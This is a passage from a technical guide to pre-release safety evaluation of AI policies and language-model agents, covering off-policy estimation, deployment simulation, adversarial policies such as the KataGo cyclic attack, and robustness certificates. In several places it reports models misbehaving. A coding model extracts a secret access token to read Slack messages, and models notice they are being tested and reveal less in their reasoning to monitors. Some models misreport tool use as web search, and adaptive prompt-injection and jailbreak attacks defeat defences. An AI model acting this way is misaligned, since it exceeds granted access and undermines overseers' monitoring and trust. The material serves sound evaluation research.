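√(0.22 × 0.15²) ≈ 7 percentage points,

more than B's whole crash rate. The number follows from the records alone, whatever formula or network the analyst uses.

Estimation can become much harder as episodes get longer. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that every policy's value is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the records cover those features as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression works well for a problem with a single step. For problems with H steps, the paper constructs environments in which any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples, because small errors multiply at each step. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion samples for an environment with only two actions and a few hundred states. *Offline Reinforcement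 Learning* (2021) proves a related result for records that cover the relevant states and actions themselves. Even with this coverage and a suitable class of predictors, the amount of data required can grow with the number of states in episodes of just three steps.

These are worst cases, and the methods work in milder ones. But an operator who relies on one of these methods has to argue that the environment is milder, and the records alone may not be enough to show that it is.

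Language-model agents have a support problem because their actions are free text. As *The Replay Gap* (2026) notes, the old model gives almost no probability to most of the actions a new model would take. Some recent methods don't use ratios. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) matches the new model's ungraded responses to the old model's graded responses with similar meanings. This works if similar responses deserve similar grades, which is doubtful for commands because one that deletes a temporary folder can differ by a few characters from one that deletes the whole disk. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on the old records and runs the new model in it. The simulator must predict how the environment responds to actions that may be missing from those records.

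### What the operator has to log

Every ratio has the old policy's action probability in the denominator, so the operator should record it when the agent acts, because reconstructing it later is risky. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), which evaluated individual turns rather than whole conversations, had to fit classifiers to the logs to approximate these probabilities. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was about 16 percentage points for the choice of tool and 5 for the style of reply. In the warehouse, an error of 5 points could turn A's 0.05% chance of entering the narrow corridor into about 5%, and a crash there would count 6 times instead of 600.

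Keeping the model's weights is not quite enough to recover the old probabilities, because training and serving software can compute different values from the same weights. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, point out that a long episode can also span several versions of the model, and the system may have discarded the earlier ones by the time the episode ends. The operator can recover the right probabilities by storing a copy of each version, which takes memory; by running a separate model for this purpose, which takes hardware; or by pausing all episodes before every update to compute them, which holds up the whole system.

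The log should therefore give the policy version and settings for each step, the state exactly as the policy received it, and the probability the deployed software used to select the action. If there are only a few possible actions, it's worth recording all their probabilities. This can be harder when the policy runs on a vendor's remote service. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that probabilities obtained by feeding recorded text back through a model depend on how the provider has built its interface.

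### Collecting records with the next policy in mind

Jiang and Xie mention that companies often add a little randomness to recommendation systems so that their logs can be used to evaluate later policies. If policy A had taken the narrow corridor in 5% of episodes instead of 0.05%, the weight there would be 6, and 3,000 episodes would have an effective sample size of about 1,300. Those 3,000 episodes would also include about 30 crashes, which would be acceptable in a simulator or with foam obstacles, but not among people.

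In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) study how to choose actions so that the evaluation is as accurate as possible. At the last decision of an episode, the best plan chooses each action with probability proportional to the new policy's probability of choosing it times the standard deviation of its outcome. For B, this means sending the robot through the narrow corridor 94% of the time, which gives a standard error of one point after about 160 episodes. To limit the harm, their method tracks a safety budget and returns to a trusted default policy whenever the budget runs out. They prove that in some environments no plan can stay within such a budget and still collect data efficiently. Their analysis assumes that the probabilities of moving between states are known, which is rarely true of a real building.

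The operator can also collect data about the dangerous part only. Suppose 100 staged trips through the narrow corridor end in 20 crashes, which gives an upper limit of about 28% there. Using the 0.1% limit for the wide corridor from the coverage audit, B's crash rate is at most

0.3 × 28% + 0.7 × 0.1% ≈ 8.4%,

with an error probability of at most 10% for the two limits together. This relies on the transport assumption for the staged trips, and on B really entering the corridor 30% of the time.

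### Deciding whether to rely on the estimate

The operator should check support before calculating anything. For each recorded state, they can list the actions that the new policy favours and the old one almost never took. B fails this check at the fork. The operator can then gather more data, or count those choices as failures and see whether the resulting limit is still acceptable. Steier recommends a formal gate that blocks deployment while coverage is poor.

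If the support is adequate, the operator should next check the effective sample size and the average weight. Where the log gives the probabilities of all actions, the operator can calculate the expected squared ratio in each recorded state by summing π_new²/π_old over the actions. At the fork, this gives 180 even if the robot never entered the narrow corridor. To certify a 1% limit, an operator should expect to need an effective sample size of at least 299, and usually far more. The zero-failure rule requires 299 clean episodes for the same limit.

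A few heavily weighted episodes may still determine the result. To check for this, the operator can reverse the outcome of the episode with the largest weight and recalculate. If A's 3,000 episodes include one safe trip through the narrow corridor, changing it to a crash raises B's estimated risk from about 0% to 20%, so an approval based on that estimate isn't safe to act on.

Once the estimate passes these checks, the operator should run a small live trial with a person ready to stop the robot. A trial of 59 episodes that ends at the first crash would have a 97% chance of rejecting B, after about 17 episodes on average. If all 59 are clean, the operator has a 5% limit based on the new policy's own behaviour and can use it to plan a longer test.

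## Testing a new language model on an older model's records

Reweighting fails for language models because the old model would almost never have written the new model's words. A developer can instead reuse only the situations, by cutting a recorded conversation off just before one of the old model's replies and having the new model write that reply. Because the new model chooses the action, the developer doesn't have to calculate a policy ratio.

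OpenAI calls this method Deployment Simulation and uses it on the models behind ChatGPT. If h stands for a conversation prefix (everything before the reply being tested), the simulated failure rate is

Σ (over all h) d_old(h) × P_new(reply fails | h),

where d_old(h) is how often h occurs in the old model's traffic. The rate in real use has d_new(h) instead. The method therefore measures how the new model acts in the old model's states. Constrained Policy Optimization makes the same substitution and adds a penalty for it. Deployment Simulation has no penalty, so its credibility depends on how well its forecasts match real use.

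### From a recorded prefix to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply in a setting that resembles the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
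4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count the share of replies that the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of three earlier models. It excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly about misleading the user, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned.

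These forecasts give failure rates per reply, whereas a certificate gives them per episode. If 35 in 100,000 replies fail, up to 0.7% of 20-reply conversations could contain a failure, or far fewer if failures cluster in a few conversations.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

Before a release, OpenAI usually tests a model on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predict whether a problem will become more or less common. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold and both methods applied, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

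The gap comes from five cases in two categories. Three are about extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts. These ties gave no direction, and the comparison counts them as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 of 10. The ties reveal a weakness of a fixed set of prompts, but the simulation's advantage on the remaining cases is small.

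The simulation did worse against a much simpler baseline, which assumes that every rate stays the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, but the test did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The published rates give a median error of about 1.5-fold for both methods.

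The simulation was closer to the real rate than last time's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. The first comparison favours the simulation, because last time's rate is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those 11 categories, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

Still, reusing the previous model's rates as the forecast can never predict a change, and the simulation sometimes did. GPT-5.2 misreported tool results in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. For invented facts, it forecast a fall from 268 to 127, but the rate rose to 322.

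The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the baselines. The advantage over difficult prompts had a p-value of 0.13 with the first forecasts, 0.006 with the second and 0.047 after the corrections, and the team does not treat the last figure as confirmation.

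The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Even an upper confidence limit would have been far too low. The forecast corresponds to three flagged cases in about 200,000 simulated replies, for which the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper limit of 3.9 per 100,000, a ninth of the real rate. The formula accounts for sampling error but not for differences between the simulation and the product.

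### Old prefixes and mismatched tools

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes / real rate).

The first factor is the effect of using another model's states, and the second is the effect of everything in the simulation that differs from the live product, such as tools that respond differently. The second factor caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

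The 2.5-fold figure comes from one change of model, so it can't serve as a general safety margin. Suppose 1% of the new model's conversations are of a kind that the old records lack, perhaps because users discover a new ability. If every reply in those conversations failed, they would add 1,000 failures per 100,000 replies, almost 30 times the rate of calculator hacking. Using recent prefixes probably helps, because misbehaviour rates often varied more between weeks under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time.

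A developer can measure the second factor before release by running the old model on its own prefixes and comparing the result with its known rates. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error in this check was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. OpenAI then compared simulations of the new model with simulations of the old one, so that errors common to both would cancel. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The significance test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for the number of categories, so ten unchanged categories would produce about one false alarm.

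In the same document, OpenAI says that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A simulation's track record starts again with each major change, even if the change is an improvement. A developer who wants to cite past accuracy in a certificate should therefore keep the old simulation running alongside the new one for at least one release.

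### Testing with public conversations

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues ran recent models on the opening portions of 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Their WildChat predictions of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

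Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models on 19 categories. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to real use, although the prefixes came from models that predate it. So ordinary requests are enough to bring out at least some new failures. But in six categories involving tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. The chats in WildChat, a public dataset, are mostly short, and about two thirds of the sample have two user messages or fewer.

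Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise from the answer alone.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial test conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll's ranking barely changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model and might share any bias the first had towards OpenAI models.

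### Failures too rare to appear

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A certificate would have to allow for a higher rate, because 200,000 replies without a failure support an upper limit of only about one in 67,000 at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure rule. For a service that sends a billion replies a day, that limit would allow about 15,000 failures a day.

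A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but the correction can't help with failures that no prefix from the older model's records would trigger.

The search for unlisted kinds of failure also cannot rule out very rare ones. With 700,000 real conversations, the team could rule out new kinds with a rate above about 0.003%, assuming that the audit never misses a kind that occurs at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds. The evidence for the first assumption is thin because the team had only one new kind to test the audit on. This was calculator hacking, which the audit found when the team applied it after the fact to simulated GPT-5.1 replies.

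### Whether the model notices the test

A model that detects a test may behave better in it than in real use. The test's failure rate would then be accurate for states that look like tests, which are rare in deployment. Old conversations should reduce this problem because real users wrote them.

Williams and colleagues gave complete records to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%, mostly because of obvious features such as exam-style questions.

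They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). These remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 27% in a set of tests for scheming. A model could recognise a test without writing that down, so the low rate is weaker evidence than the classification result.

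### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Coding agents are harder to simulate because a single reply can include many commands that read or change files. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model invent the tools' responses.

This tool simulator is given the original run, can look up responses to similar commands, and can execute code in a copy of the project as it stood at the time. It also has read-only access to network services. Williams and colleagues tested it on coding tasks from about 120,000 runs inside OpenAI. A judge model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. The simulated one passed as real 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing.

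A simulated tool response can be plausible but wrong. If an agent tries to delete a database, "permission denied" and "deleted" both look realistic, but only the second leads to a disaster. Comparing the simulation's predictions with real outcomes is a better check, and OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family. The simulation predicted that the model would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. The forecast was easier because some of the prefixes came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

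OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra's count gives an upper limit of about 0.084%, at 95% confidence, on its rate of flagged replies in this simulation.

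Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs, so the close match found with GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats does not hold here. The comparison is imperfect because the original runs came from several models and Astra may mention tests more often in real work too. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge test, in which Astra's simulated runs passed as real 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

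But the monitor judges misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and in separate tests OpenAI found that Astra reveals less about its misbehaviour in that reasoning than Sol does. Some of the drop from 73 to 34 may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own artificial tests and found spoken awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests provide little evidence about how well aligned the model is.

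### Switching models partway through a task

Some products switch between language models during a task to save money. *The Replay Gap* examines the common shortcut of testing the switching rule on old logs. Developers look up what the other model wrote when it did the same task and assume the rest of the run would have gone as recorded.

The experiment used two small models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, which tried to fix bugs in real software within 50 steps. One model worked on a task to the end. The experimenter then repeated its recorded commands to rebuild the files as they stood 30% or 70% of the way through, and let the other model continue from there. In a control run, the original model continued from the same point. The rebuilding was almost perfect, with one mismatched return code in 11,702 commands.

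The table gives the share of the old run's remaining steps that came before the first difference. From that difference on, the old log contains states that the new run may never reach.

| Change of model | Point of the switch | Still valid after the switch | Still valid in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
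| Large to small | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

In the controls, the small model departed from its own earlier run more than 90% of the time, even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely word. The software that ran it used low-precision arithmetic, and small rounding differences can change which word the model chooses. Without a control, one would attribute all such departures to the switch between models. The large model repeated itself much more reliably, so the switches from large to small give the clearest evidence.

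The measure counts two commands as different if a single character differs, even if they do the same thing. A share of 3% therefore doesn't mean that risk estimates from the old log are wrong in 97% of cases.

There is less evidence on outcomes. Five switched runs ended differently from the original run. Three solved a bug that the small model had not, and two failed to solve the only bug that the large model had solved. None of the 359 control runs changed the outcome. But the five changes come from only three bugs, and if switches and controls were equally likely to cause a change, all three would come from switched runs one time in eight. The models originally solved at most 3% of the tasks, which left little room for outcomes to change.

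*The Replay Gap* also compared predictions made from the old logs with the real outcomes. The predictions were correct in 97% to 100% of runs, because almost every run failed and the prediction was usually failure. They were wrong in all five runs where success was either predicted or achieved by the switch. High accuracy can also be misleading in safety tests, where the rare outcome is harm instead of success. If an agent causes harm in 0.1% of runs, a method that always predicts "no harm" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every harmful run.

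### Why one reply can work where a long replay fails

Deployment Simulation stops after the new model's reply, so unlike a replay, it doesn't rely on what the old log records next. In a replay, if a new agent departs from the old run at 75% of steps, only 25% of the old states are still valid after one step, and about 6% after two. Most of the remaining log then records the results of commands that the new agent did not give.

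The prefix contains the old model's earlier replies, which the new model would have worded differently. In a chat this often matters little, because the user's request largely determines whether the next reply is dangerous. A forecast also only has to be right on average over many conversations, whereas a replay requires the same state to occur again. The difference in wording doesn't arise in the first exchange, because the old model hasn't replied yet. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several exchanges in a row and saw no meaningful improvement.

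In a coding task, the agent's earlier commands have changed the files it now works on, so the old model's influence on the state is much stronger. Suppose a new agent tends to give itself administrator rights early in a task and delete the wrong files later. The old agent's prefixes contain few states with those rights, so a test of the new agent's next reply after each prefix would find the first habit but mostly miss the second. The same gap occurs with a robot that drives too fast in a corridor its predecessor rarely entered.

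To find the second habit, the developer has to let the new agent continue to the end of the task, as in the experiment on switching. Some runs should start at the beginning of the task, with none of the older model's actions to distort the result. This works well for software in a closed container, but not for a task that involves real customers or a bank's live systems.

### Learned world models

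A learned world model, a simulator trained on old records, could fill that gap. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* builds one for tasks such as shopping on a mock website. The agent reads a simulated observation and chooses an action, and the world model generates the next observation. It generates each observation as a whole, in compressed form, because in text written word by word, an early error would affect every later word. Another part of the model predicts the reward.

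In six set-ups, the method ranked versions of an agent by how well they would perform in the real environment. The average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The best of five older estimators reached 0.48, partly because of rounding artefacts. The policy ratios for whole runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, a range far too wide for reweighting to work.

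The test was fairly easy, though. Most of the versions were the same agent with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its actions replaced by random ones, and more randomness usually makes an agent worse. Five of the six set-ups had only five versions to rank, and in one of those the confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1. A correct ranking also doesn't measure the size of the risk. Agents that fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of episodes have the same ranking as agents that fail in 10%, 20% and 30%.

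This world model favours responses after which the new agent would probably act as the old records show, whereas a real environment's response to an action doesn't depend on what the agent would do next. Dividing by the old agent's action probabilities would cancel this effect, but the method leaves them out because they are usually unknown. The effect improves the rankings, but it also steers the simulation away from situations where the new agent would do something unfamiliar, which are the situations a safety tester most needs to see.

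Small errors in the simulated responses also accumulate. If the responses differ from the real ones by 0.1% in total variation at every step, the estimated failure rate over 50 steps can be off by up to 5 percentage points. The paper gives no bound on the overall error. OpenAI's tool simulator reduces the problem by running code in a copy of the real project where possible and simulating only the rest.

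For now, a developer can use a world model to decide which candidates and tasks to test first. The developer can check a predicted failure by running that task in a rebuilt environment. Even if the model predicts no failures, the developer needs real runs before certifying the agent.

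## Testing against an adversary that chooses the states

Running the new agent on real tasks shows how often it fails in ordinary use, but not how often it fails when someone is trying to make it fail. In the warehouse, policy A's crash rate rises from 0.02% to 20% when an adversary blocks the wide corridor before every episode.

The certificate has the same gap whenever other agents share the environment. As with rare states in the coverage audit, a bound of ε on the overall failure rate bounds the failure rate against any one opponent only by ε divided by that opponent's share of the certifying runs. It gives no bound for an opponent who was absent from those runs. A ratio cap can't supply one, because an adversary has no reason to behave like earlier opponents.

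### Exploitability and why a trained adversary only bounds it from below

Game theorists have a measure for how badly a policy can do against its worst opponent. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The *best response* to a policy π is the opponent that leaves π with the lowest average result, and the value of the game, v*, is the average result that perfect play can guarantee. For a single player, the definition used by Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, comes to

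exploitability of π = v* − (average result of π against its best response).

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. A player who always chooses rock averages 0 against random opponents, the same as a perfect player, so even a million rounds against random opponents would not reveal the weakness. But an opponent who always chooses paper wins every round against this player, whose exploitability is therefore 1, the highest possible.

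Subtracting from v* keeps unavoidable failures from counting against a policy. For example, if an adversary can block both corridors, no robot can cross the warehouse, so every policy has a worst-case failure rate of 100% but an exploitability of zero.

An exact best response requires a search through the whole game, which is out of the question for Go, with its roughly 10^172 positions. The practical alternative is to freeze the agent under test, which makes it a fixed part of the environment, and train an opponent against it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The result is an *adversarial policy*, an agent that makes another agent fail through legal actions in a shared environment. (The violation-seeking policies used earlier to train danger estimates drive the tested robot itself.)

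The trained opponent can't do better than the best response, so

failure rate against the trained adversary ≤ worst-case failure rate.

A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least as bad as the failure it caused. If the attack fails, there is still no upper limit on how bad the worst case could be, because a better adversary may exist.

Timbers and colleagues measured how far a trained adversary fell short of the worst case in a simplified poker game where they could calculate the worst case exactly. The worst-case loss for a policy that always calls was 2.33 big blinds per game, added up over both seats (the big blind is a standard forced bet). Their trained adversary found a loss of 1.61, or 69% of the worst case, while a search method designed for poker found 99%. Against a policy that acts at random, the trained adversary found 99% and the poker method only 65%. So a tester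 can't pick one attack method in advance and assume it will come close to the worst case.

### Simulated robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked existing policies for simulated two-player contests, including a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling and a game in which a runner must get past a blocker. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps against a frozen victim and was rewarded only for the final result.

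In the runner's game, a normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The adversary in the penalty shoot-out never stood up either.

The researchers then fixed the runner's observation of its opponent so that it always showed an ordinary starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of episodes against the same adversary, although it did worse than before against a normal blocker. This is good evidence that the adversary had won by influencing what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way.

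They also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activity that a normal opponent produced, then calculated how likely the activity produced by other opponents was under that model. The adversary produced the least likely activity. But an opponent moving at random produced activity that was almost as unlikely, and it won less than 1% of episodes in the runner's game and in sumo. Unfamiliar input alone therefore does not explain the defeats. The adversary had found particular inputs to which the victim responded badly.

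Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues attacked the retrained runner, they found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first had originally, by lying down where the runner would trip over it. A runner retrained only against the adversary also lost its ability to deal with normal blockers, so a repair can invalidate a certificate based on ordinary opponents.

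These victims were below human standard, which left open whether a stronger agent would have such weaknesses.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source program that, in normal play, is far better than any human at the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture enemy stones, and the game ends when both pass. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead with a budget measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines.

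Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries by having them play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries learned only from their own turns. When they looked ahead, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies, which requires running the network on chosen positions but not access to its weights. Training began against older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

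The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's latest network playing without search. It left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with, those stones kept the surrounding territory from counting, so the adversary won on points.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the outcome. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. The zero-failure rule puts the upper limit on this adversary's win rate at 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, won 1,048 of 1,048 games.

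The second adversary used a different strategy, now called the cyclic attack. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, so an alarm based on that estimate would come too late.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Cyclic adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
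| With the passing repair | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| With the passing repair | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Without the repair | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Without the repair | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Without the repair | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Without the repair | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, although the last two rows rest on so few games that the difference between them could be due to chance. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

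Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so no ranking by strength would have predicted the result. People had been playing KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

An attacker may not need access to the victim. The adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

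### Three defences and what came after

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from cyclic positions. A network trained this way, using only 32 visits, won all 50 test games against the original adversary. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network playing at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence in later versions, along with two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a kind of network that relates distant parts of an image more directly than KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view from small neighbourhoods. (KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might be to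 blame.)

| Defence | Known adversaries | Newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (December 2023 network) | original adversary never wins | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | win a few per cent of games | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | original adversary wins 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the win rate in the first row falls to 27% at 65,536 visits. But another cyclic adversary won 56% of games at the same number of visits against KataGo's May 2024 network, which had been trained on even more attack positions. The team also found an unrelated weakness in the December network. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The adversary won 91% of games with this attack at 512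 visits.

The nine-round defence had some success. An adversary trained separately against the final version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training didn't help. Tseng and colleagues think full protection may be possible with a large enough collection of attacks, but finding them takes a lot of computing power. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. Most of the new attacks were also variants of the cyclic one, and the networks had to learn to defend against each separately, whereas a person who has learned to defend against one variant can handle the others.

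Later in 2024, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games from the original attack, this cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The result belongs in the table's middle column because those games came from a known adversary. The vision transformer also did well against a known adversary but then lost to a new one.

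*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gives broader evidence that old attacks are a poor test of new defences. It tested six defences against the same 432 trained attackers, which differed only in their training settings and attacked by disturbing the agent's observations. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another.

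### Certificates for small disturbances

Some certificates do hold against every adversary of a specified kind. Usually, the adversary can alter the agent's observations, such as the pixels of a camera image, but only by a limited amount.

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) looks for the largest disturbance r at which a simulated car is certain to stay out of unsafe states for a fixed number of steps. From a known starting state, the method works out every action that a disturbance of size r or less could make the policy choose. It simulates each of those actions and repeats the calculation in the resulting states until the last step. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, r is safe and the method tries a larger value. Most disturbances leave the chosen action unchanged, so the tree of simulated actions stays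 small. In tests over 15 steps, the method examined less than 0.001% of the possible tree.

The certificate rules out all failures, which no number of clean episodes can do, but only for one starting state and 5 to 15 steps. It also requires an environment with no randomness that the tester can simulate. Policies without suitable training received no meaningful certificate.

*Policy smoothing* allows longer episodes and random environments but gives a statistical guarantee. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy sees it. The noise partly hides a small deliberate disturbance, so the disturbance can change the odds of any outcome only by a limited amount. The paper bounds the average total reward. For the probability of failure, the same argument turns a limit of ε, measured with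 the noise on, into

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and B is the size of all the episode's disturbances together (the square root of the sum of their squares). A limit of 0.1% becomes 1.8% if B equals σ, and 14% if B is twice σ. Over 100 steps, B = σ allows a disturbance of only a tenth of σ at each step. The certificate also applies only to the policy with the noise, which may do its job less well. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses the same kind of certificate and trains policies so that it covers larger disturbances.

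Neither method covers an opponent who moves freely. When the blocker lies down, the runner's observations change far more than any certified r allows, but they are still accurate because the blocker really is on the ground. The opponent's actions also change the state itself, and the change persists. In one of the highway scenarios used by Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, all the other cars travel at constant speed, so the certificate doesn't cover a driver who swerves or brakes on purpose. Resistance to such a driver wouldn't protect the car against altered pixels, which driving can't produce, so a tester worried about both threats needs evidence for each.

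### Language-model agents and attackers who adapt

An agent that reads emails, web pages or files takes in text that strangers wrote. In *prompt injection*, an attacker chooses part of the agent's state by placing instructions in that text to make the agent act against its user's interests.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 defences against such attacks and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's restrictions. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

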